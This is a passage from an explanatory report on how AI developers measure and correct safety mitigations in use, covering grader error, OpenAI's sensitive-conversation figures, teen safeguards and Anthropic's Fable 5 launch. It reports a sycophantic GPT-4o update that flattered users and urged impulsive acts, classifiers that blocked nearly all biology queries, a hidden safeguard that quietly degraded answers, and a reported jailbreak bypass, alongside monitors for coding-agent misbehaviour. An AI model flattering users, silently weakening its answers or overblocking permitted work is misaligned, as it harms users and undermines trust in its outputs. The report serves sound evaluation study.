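With the figures from before the mitigation, this is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%, the true rate. But the result depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f changes it a lot. If the developer estimated f at 0.09%, it would get 0.021%, about twice the true rate, and at 0.11% it would get a negative rate. To measure f to within 0.0025 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 6 million harmless replies.

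If f stays the same, the developer can measure a change without knowing f, because subtracting one period's reported rate from the other's cancels the false flags. But a mitigation may change f. If the new replies mention suicide more often because they refer people to helplines, the grader may wrongly flag more of them. A rise in f from 0.1% to 0.105% would raise the reported rate slightly, to 0.1095%, even though the true rate had halved.

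A better solution is to have people read everything the grader flags. In a million replies from before the change, they would read 1,090 and find 90 harmful ones. Dividing 90 by the recall gives the correct number, 100, and f no longer affects the estimate.

Having people check the grader's flags also makes a randomised comparison much smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting the halved rate, a developer that relied on the grader alone would need about 8.3 million replies in each group. If people checked the flags and made no mistakes, about 520,000 per group would be enough, and they would read only about 1,100 replies in total. Both group sizes assume that the replies are independent, so a developer with many replies from the same users would need more.

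The estimate still depends on recall, which is hard to measure when real examples are scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4. On two test sets, the monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of cases. OpenAI also ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that its staff had rated as severity 3, and measured a recall of 97.6%. On 63 borderline transcripts, recall was 69%.

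The monitor ran ten times on each transcript, but the sample is still only 21 cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 on every run, the data would still be compatible with it missing up to 13% of such transcripts.

Problems that nobody anticipated are even harder to catch. OpenAI removed the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still notice that kind. The monitor gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a score of at least 2, but it gave a score of 3 to fewer than half of them. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts with a score of 3 or 4, so the monitor might flag a new problem in a transcript that nobody reads. The company is developing further checks to send unusual cases with lower scores to a person.

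### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often people showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It also estimated how much an update to its default model had reduced poor replies. The table shows these estimates next to the company's test results.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
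|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies in use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Good replies in a hard automated test, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

NPR calculated that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is about 1.35 million people. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Some people belong in more than one column, so adding the columns would count them more than once.

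All these shares are very sensitive to the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false positives. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The falls of 65% and 80% are relative to the version of GPT-5 from 15 August 2025. A "poor" reply is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, a much broader category than dangerous replies. The announcement gives no rates before and after the update, so a 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The comparisons are also over time, without a control group. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to the new model and additional safeguards together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

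The hard automated tests suggest even larger improvements for two of the three subjects. The share of poor replies fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so a new model could do better on these cases even if it had just as many weaknesses elsewhere.

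The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they don't depend on an automated grader. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that human review can't remove all the error from a production estimate. Their ratings showed smaller falls, but these don't contradict the larger ones because the baseline was GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. All three methods found an improvement in every category, so the new model very probably is better, but the size of the improvement in use is uncertain.

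OpenAI's 2026 publications mostly use other measures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It reports that in tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

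These results come from deliberately difficult test conversations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT now gives a poor reply in everyday use. They also depend heavily on the starting point. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* uses deployment simulation to forecast how often the model will violate policies in ordinary traffic. For example, OpenAI expected about 0.056% of the model's turns to break its harassment policy. That figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the product, where other safeguards also apply.

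None of these figures shows whether the reductions of 65% to 80% have lasted. That is very hard to tell when a developer publishes a reduction one year and then changes the measure. OpenAI warned in 2025 that later figures might not be comparable.

### Who can check the figures?

Outsiders can't recalculate these figures because the logs behind them are private. But they can open accounts and send test messages, as Common Sense Media did before it called ChatGPT for teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such tests can prove that a failure happens, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

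Governments and independent laboratories get better access. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists the American and British AI safety institutes among its outside testers, along with Apollo Research and METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own. The company says it reports their findings in its system cards where possible. Its examples are tests of a model's abilities and tests for scheming, which could be done very well and still leave a claim about production traffic unchecked.

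To check such a claim, an auditor would need to choose the sample, because the company could otherwise pick a favourable week. The auditor would also need the grader's exact instructions and enough staff to label the flagged replies without knowing which version of the model produced them.

Recall would be the hardest part to measure. In the invented example, the grader misses 10 harmful replies in a million, so an auditor would have to read about 100,000 unflagged replies to find one. A more practical method would be to add known harmful conversations to the grader's queue and count how many it catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

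An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems, could do all this without taking private conversations outside the company. The evaluator could also notice if the company changes a grader or a threshold partway through a measurement. This works only if the evaluator can publish unwelcome results and the company can't end the contract because of them.

The law provides some outside pressure. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet these duties and those on catastrophic risk under a Californian law, the TFAIA. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. However, rules about catastrophic risks are unlikely to lead anyone to check a claim about emotional reliance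 unless regulators interpret them broadly. An audit could also confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing whether its figures are right.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. By October 2026, it had already released a first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The new reports will still contain only OpenAI's own figures. They would be much more useful than a single announcement if OpenAI kept its definitions fixed, gave rates as well as percentage changes, and regraded old samples whenever it changed the grader.

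### Fewer harmful outputs or less harm?

A fall in harmful outputs, even if measured perfectly, may not mean an equal fall in harm, because people who get a refusal can turn to another company's chatbot, an open-weight model or a search engine. If a safeguard blocks 1,000 people who want help with a scam and 700 of them get the same help elsewhere, it has prevented at most 300 people from getting it, though the company's own logs would show 1,000 successes.

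For some dangers, few other systems can give the same help, so blocking a request is more useful. Safeguards can also slow down people who switch to another system, which matters if some of them give up.

The number of conversations about suicide is a poor measure of harm. It would rise if ChatGPT made people feel worse, but also if more people who were already suicidal found it helpful and came back. The psychologist Vaile Wright, quoted by NPR, points out that chatbots appeal to many people because they are free, always available and don't judge. A refusal might improve a company's figures while leaving a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

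A single reply can also meet every guideline and still be part of a harmful pattern. Rottenberg was suicidal, and her therapist didn't know. Scoring replies one at a time can't show whether the chatbot made it easier for her to hide this or whether she would have told nobody anyway.

Measuring harm directly would mean following people after the conversation ends, which raises serious privacy problems and requires very large samples. If 10 in 100,000 users died by suicide each year and a mitigation prevented a tenth of those deaths, a randomised comparison would need about 15 million people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Studying less extreme outcomes would be far more realistic. With users' consent, a developer could randomly assign them to one of two supportive styles of reply, then ask a few weeks later whether they had told a friend or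 a doctor how they felt.

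## Why do results in use differ from results in trials?

Trials can make a system look better or worse than it is in use. Difficult prompts usually make it look worse because they are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's difficult prompts had this effect for GPT-5.4. A fixed set of attacks usually makes a system look better because real attackers adapt.

A test counts every attack in its set equally, but real attackers drop the attacks that fail and repeat the ones that work. Suppose a set contains 1,000 known attacks, of which 990 never work and 10 work 80% of the time. The attack success rate in the test is 0.8%. If someone finds one of the ten and posts it on a forum, the success rate among people who copy it is 80%, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Meanwhile, people who never attack the system might get a harmful reply once in 100,000 messages, so no single correction factor can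 convert the test result into both rates.

Ordinary users, not just attackers, also adapt to a chatbot's replies. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp, using simulated users who could reply up to ten times. In one exchange, a chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user played the symptom down without adding any medical information. A trial that scored only the first reply would have counted this as a success. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) keeps the details of a scenario fixed and varies how openly a simulated teenager talks and how they respond to refusals or suggestions. This makes the trial more realistic, but it covers only the reactions the researchers thought of.

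### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

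The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which replies training encourages. People often like being agreed with, so these ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

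The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's fixed tests. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide. In a small randomised comparison (an A/B test), people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

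The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The A/B test probably showed correctly which version people preferred. A larger test would have measured that preference more precisely but still would not have revealed the problem. The ratings were also a poor independent check, because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to train the model.

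Average approval can hide the harm even when some users dislike the new replies. Suppose 2% of conversations involve someone with a dangerous plan, and the update lowers approval from 80% to 60% in these but raises it from 80% to 82% in the rest. Overall approval still rises to about 81.6%. In practice, approval might rise in the dangerous conversations too, since someone whose plan the model praises may be pleased that day and regret the plan weeks later. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

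Testers could have caught this with a fairly simple trial, by presenting the model with bad plans and false beliefs and counting how often it endorsed them. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and already had research on emotional reliance, so it could have thought of such a test before releasing the update. After the withdrawal, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

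### Long conversations and scattered warning signs

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. Even without this effect, a longer conversation would be more likely to contain a violation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, a test conversation with five replies has about a 5% chance of containing a violation, while a real one with 100 replies has about a 63% chance.

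Longer conversations can produce more failures because they give the model more chances to fail, or because the safeguard weakens as the conversation goes on. To separate these effects, a trial has to record when the first failure happens. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) does this with simulated patients who start with everyday stress and gradually push the model towards replies it shouldn't give. The researchers end each conversation at the first violation and record the turn. If the chance of a violation rises from turn to turn instead of staying the same, the safeguard is getting weaker.

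Sometimes no single reply is harmful on its own. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that, across nine chatbots, mental health risks typically built up over several turns.

By October 2025 OpenAI had built a test from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on them. The failure rate per conversation depends on whether that figure describes whole conversations or single replies. At 95% reliability per conversation, 1 in 20 of these hard cases fails. At 95% per reply, if errors are independent, about 40% of conversations with ten risky moments would contain a failure.

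Even a long test can make the danger more obvious than people do in real conversations. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, written with three mental health support workers. Each contains five warning signs, such as sleeping badly or avoiding friends, which are more worrying together than separately. In one version the user mentions all five in message 21, while in the other the user mentions one in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, among requests for help with everyday tasks such as cooking.

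Two of the support workers decided how strong the reply to message 21 should be. The weakest acceptable reply gently suggested support, and the strongest dealt with the person's safety before the task. The table shows how often six models met that standard and how often they at least suggested support.

| Model | Met standard, signs together | Met standard, signs spread out | Suggested support, signs together | Suggested support, signs spread out |
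|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |

Both versions are equally long, so length alone can't explain the drop. The models responded less strongly because the signs were scattered. This is a different weakness from the one OpenAI described, and a long test conversation with an explicit crisis at the end wouldn't reveal it.

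GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, so its 3% doesn't mean that it nearly always ignored the user. In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers wanted a firmer reply than a suggestion of support. Their expectations hardly changed when the signs were spread out, with only one of the two expecting a weaker reply, in one scenario.

Some features of the study may affect the size of the gap. Peart and colleagues scored only the reply to message 21, so a model that urged the user to see a doctor after message 11 and didn't repeat the advice would get no credit. The judge was a Claude model, which might favour other Claude models. But the first author agreed with the judge almost perfectly when scoring 80 replies without seeing the user's message or knowing which version each reply came from. A slight bias in the judge couldn't plausibly explain the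 difference between 3% and 87%.

The researchers also tested the models through an API with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off. The 3% shows how much a trial of the model can miss if every test user describes all their troubles at once. It doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT responds well, because ChatGPT adds classifiers and the safety summaries described earlier, which might catch some of what GPT-5.5 missed in these tests. Real conversations may also be harder than the tests, since they can run to thousands of turns over several weeks.

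### When the whole chain fails

Some mitigations depend on several systems and people, and can fail often even when each step does well in its own test. Before ChatGPT can alert a parent about a teenager in danger, it has to treat the account as a teenager's, and the parent has to have linked their own account to it. Then an automated check has to flag the conversation, an OpenAI employee has to confirm the danger, and the alert has to arrive. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the parent gets the alert only about 77% of the time.

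Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested the whole chain from outside. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* on 7 October 2026. The assessment covers more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent one set in July and early August, then sent the same prompts again from the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August.

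In a separate test of the alerts, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and spent up to an hour on each, explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent account received an alert. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all from accounts with longer histories. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

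OpenAI disputes the test. It told Common Sense Media afterwards that accounts must be linked for three hours before a parent can get alerts. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the company said most of the testing may have finished before the three hours had passed. Bonifacic reports that OpenAI also said a technical issue may have caused delays. Common Sense Media replied that some, but not all, of its accounts were inside the three-hour window, and it stood by its findings.

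The four alerts fit both explanations, because an account with weeks of history has also been linked for much longer than three hours, unless the parent joined late. Testers could find out which one matters by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then sending the same messages.

The results for the new accounts are still informative if some of them were past the window. Suppose there were 13 accounts and no alerts arrived. If alerts were active on all 13, the true chance of an alert would be at most about 21%, with 95% confidence. If alerts were active on only six, the limit would be about 39%. Both are far too low for parents to rely on. But these limits assume that failures are independent, and a temporary fault at OpenAI could have blocked every alert at once.

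OpenAI might have avoided part of this dispute by testing the product as a worried parent would use it, starting from the moment the accounts are linked. The Family Online Safety Institute had already found delayed enforcement in OpenAI's earlier parental controls when it tested them with a simulated teen account in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

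ChatGPT's replies were often good even when no alert followed. In one test, it recognised a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of physical danger, and advised the user to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. A developer who graded only the text would have been right to pass this reply, but the grade would not have shown whether OpenAI would alert a parent.

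Referrals to outside help were less consistent. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the launch and 23% after it. It also named a specific kind of professional in 68% of cases before the launch and 58% after. If testers sent each prompt once per round and the replies were independent, a change in hotline referrals this large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Other changes to ChatGPT between the two rounds could explain some of the drop.

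OpenAI says its own data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18s over the same period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. Both claims could be true. For example, 1,000 teenagers in danger might use the service in each period. If ChatGPT gave a hotline number to 330 of them at first and 230 later, while the number of other teenagers who saw one rose from 500 to 2,000, the total would rise from 830 to 2,230 even though fewer teenagers in danger got one. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish what share of the conversations that needed a referral got one.

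Common Sense Media and OpenAI also disagree about what some features are for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting the "@study" prefix. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure, while OpenAI says it meant the feature to be flexible, not a strict barrier. A trial can't settle this disagreement until someone specifies what the feature is supposed to achieve.

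Both sides have interests at stake. OpenAI is defending its product, and Common Sense Media sponsored a California law that will require crisis referrals and parental alerts. The institute also receives money from the AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

### Users and products outside the trial

A mitigation can work wherever it runs and still protect few people if it doesn't reach most of those who need it. ChatGPT for Teens helps only teenagers whose accounts are in it. When the institute's testers registered as adults and then said they were 13, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to teen mode during many days of testing. OpenAI says it needs more than a user's statement to determine age and applies some protections in the meantime. A trial that used only correctly registered teen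 accounts would leave out teenagers registered as adults.

The same company's products can also have different protections. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's parental controls, including alerts, on 29 September 2025. A day later it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) lists Sora's personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages as the settings parents could adjust. Common Sense Media found that parents couldn't receive alerts about worrying material in Sora. Testers could also make light-hearted videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and the app showed no crisis resources. A trial of ChatGPT's alerts, however well designed, wouldn't have revealed these problems in Sora.

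Suppose a company has two products, and without a safeguard, 80% of its harmful outputs would occur in the first and 20% in the second. A safeguard that stops 95% of harmful outputs in the first product but is missing from the second stops 76% across the company. The true figure is lower if people who get a refusal in the first product then move to the second.

Mitigations can also cover some subjects better than others. In November 2025 Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, said companies had concentrated on suicide prevention, but the chatbots still failed across conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Good results on suicide prevention are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles other mental health problems.

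### What better trials can remove

Developers could have caught most of these failures before release. They can test for sycophancy, include long test conversations with warning signs scattered through them, and try a whole alert system with newly linked accounts. They can also check which safeguards every product and type of account has. Developers can partly address two causes from the section on forecasting as well. They can correct differences between a simulated environment and the real product, and they can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by building them from real conversations.

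Simulations can't remove the part of the gap between trials and use that comes from people's reactions to the release, because they can include only reactions that someone has already thought of or seen. Attackers develop new methods against the safeguards they meet, and ordinary users find uses that no earlier model allowed. Some effects on users also take weeks to appear.

Trials can also miss problems that come with new abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests for that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Trials of the next model can use those tests to catch the same behaviour.

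### How large is the gap?

To measure the gap between results in trials and results in use, researchers have to test for the same kind of failure in the same model version, with the same grader, in both settings. Williams and colleagues' comparison for ChatGPT comes closest, but it covers one company's product and mostly ordinary users.

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 on sensitive conversations allow a partial calculation. They compare the same two versions of GPT-5 in hard tests and in use, but give only percentage reductions for use. That is enough to work out how the ratio between the two rates changed:

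change in ratio = (share of poor replies remaining in use) / (share remaining in the test)

For psychosis and mania, the rate of poor replies in the test fell from 73% to 8%, or about 11% of its earlier value. The rate in use fell to 35% of its earlier value. The ratio of the rate in use to the rate in the test therefore rose by a factor of about 3.2. This ratio rose by a factor of about 3.3 for emotional reliance and fell to about 0.9 of its earlier value for suicide and self-harm.

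If a developer had calculated a conversion factor on the old version and applied it to the new one, their estimate of the rate of poor replies in use would have been about a third of the actual rate for two of the three subjects.

There is much less public evidence about deliberate misuse. Red-teaming results show how often paid testers succeed, but not how often real attackers do in use. That rate is hard to measure because a company can count only the attacks it eventually detects, and the attacks that matter most are those that got past its checks.

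## How are mitigations corrected after release?

When a safeguard fails or blocks too much after release, the developer has to judge how serious the problem is, limit the damage, and fix the safeguard without causing too many new errors.

A repair usually starts with a report from a user or security researcher, or something a reviewer notices in the logs. Staff reproduce the failure and estimate how much harm it could do, a step called triage. If the danger seems serious, they immediately take a temporary measure. They then collect examples of the failure, along with harmless requests that resemble them, and retrain the check. Before releasing it, they test how many of the failures it catches and how many harmless requests it newly flags. Retraining on one attack can easily add false flags, so the second test is needed even when staff are in a hurry.

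The table compares four temporary measures, based on how each one works.

| Temporary measure | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the previous version | Removes any fault that came with the new version | Everyone loses the new version's improvements |
| Narrower access | Keeps the system available to trusted users | The developer must already know who its users are |
| Lower threshold | Needs no retraining | Flags more harmless requests and still misses attacks that score very low |
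| Block on the attack's exact wording | Affects few other users | Fails once someone rewords the attack |

OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which made sense because the update had introduced the fault. A rollback is less useful if the old version has the same fault.

Anthropic had to correct the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in the two months after its release on 9 June 2026. Users objected to a hidden safeguard, researchers at Amazon found a bypass, and the biology classifier blocked far more than necessary. Most of the technical evidence about these corrections comes from Anthropic.

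### A deliberately strict launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer cybersecurity restrictions, to a small group of defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. If Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The classifiers were also used to detect distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

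At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned these classifiers more strictly than it wanted so that it could release the model sooner, and promised to reduce false flags later. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections partly to start refining them.

There is a good argument for starting with strict mitigations, because a developer can unblock a student's biology question next month but can't undo an attack. However, strict mitigations also block people who did nothing wrong, and those people have to trust the developer to keep working on the problem once the model is selling well.

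Before launch, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers still block. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

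Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups to explain what falls inside the margin. Fable 5 should refuse prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. It should also refuse high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though many security professionals do this legitimately. Anthropic wants to allow much of the low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of it as part of the margin. It wants to allow benign work, such as debugging, and considers any blocks there probable errors.

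A wide margin helps against jailbreaks because they often make a harmful request look only somewhat safer. For example, a jailbreak might lower the danger score of a request for an exploit from 0.9 to 0.5. A classifier that blocks scores above 0.6 would let the request through, but one that blocks scores above 0.3 would still stop it.

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 also blocks every harmless request that scores between the two. There may be many of these for each extra harmful request the classifier stops. A developer can avoid blocking some of them by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but this takes longer than changing the threshold.

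### Rates per session and per query

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers, because the Fable figure covers more subjects and counts a whole session as affected even if the system flagged only one message.

Suppose every session has 20 messages and 5% of sessions contain a fallback. If the classifiers flag one message in each of those sessions, they flag 0.25% of all messages. If they would flag every message in those sessions, the rate is 5% of all messages. Both rates are compatible with the published figure.

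The share of replies written by the older model differs from both the share of sessions with a fallback and the share of messages flagged. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that after a fallback, the system can send later messages in the conversation straight to Opus 4.8. If it does this from the fifth message of 20, Opus 4.8 writes 16 of the replies. If 5% of such sessions had a fallback, Opus 4.8 would write 4% of all replies, although the classifiers had flagged only 0.25% of messages.

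None of these averages describes a biologist's experience. Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure. Anthropic was worried about speeding up competitors who might not have comparable safeguards, according to its system card, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

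This safeguard made Fable 5 less effective without switching to Opus 4.8 or notifying the user. Its methods included changing the prompt and steering the model's activations, according to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that percentage refers to messages, it would be about 30,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily messages.

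The secrecy angered users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports concerns that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it reliably for research in the public interest. A researcher who got a poor answer wouldn't know whether Fable 5 lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened it.

Hidden safeguards also make errors harder to correct. Users can report a wrongly flagged request only if they know it was flagged. Anthropic could look for such errors in its own logs, but without help from the users, who can best explain why their requests were legitimate.

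Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would see the reason. It said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives.

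This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees each block can keep rewording the request until the blocks stop. But secrecy only delays this, since a determined attacker could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. Meanwhile, honest users get bad answers that they may rely on. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

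A developer can also make probing more expensive by charging for blocked requests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. By September 2026, it was charging for some of them on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including those blocked for biology or frontier AI development, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards" (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*). The company says it chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but legitimate users are still charged when one of these classifiers blocks their request by mistake.

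### Amazon's report and the export controls

On 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

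The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal instrument, an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. The order covered people outside the United States and non-citizens inside it, including Anthropic employees.

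Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The order formally restricted who could use the models, but it worked like a rollback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

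In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Another source said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. These accounts could be partly consistent if officials thought they had described the problem and Anthropic thought they had given it too little detail to act on.

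Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model. Anthropic says every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop almost every new release. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

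The government's concern about timing was reasonable. During the first hours, nobody outside Amazon could be sure how far the technique went, so waiting for proof of serious harm would have been risky. That is a strong reason for a quick temporary restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction had to cover every foreign user and every subject.

Sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days might have been a better first step, because it would have left most users unaffected. However, a technique that stopped the classifiers from recognising dangerous requests might also have bypassed this rule.

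The process was also unusually quick for a decision that affected so many people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the office responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and weren't required to (S&P Global, 2026).

Security professionals were among those who lost access. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that companies would respond by removing abilities that defenders need. The signatories also criticized Anthropic, describing Fable 5's safeguards as so sensitive that they had become a joke among security workers on launch day (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

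### How serious was the bypass?

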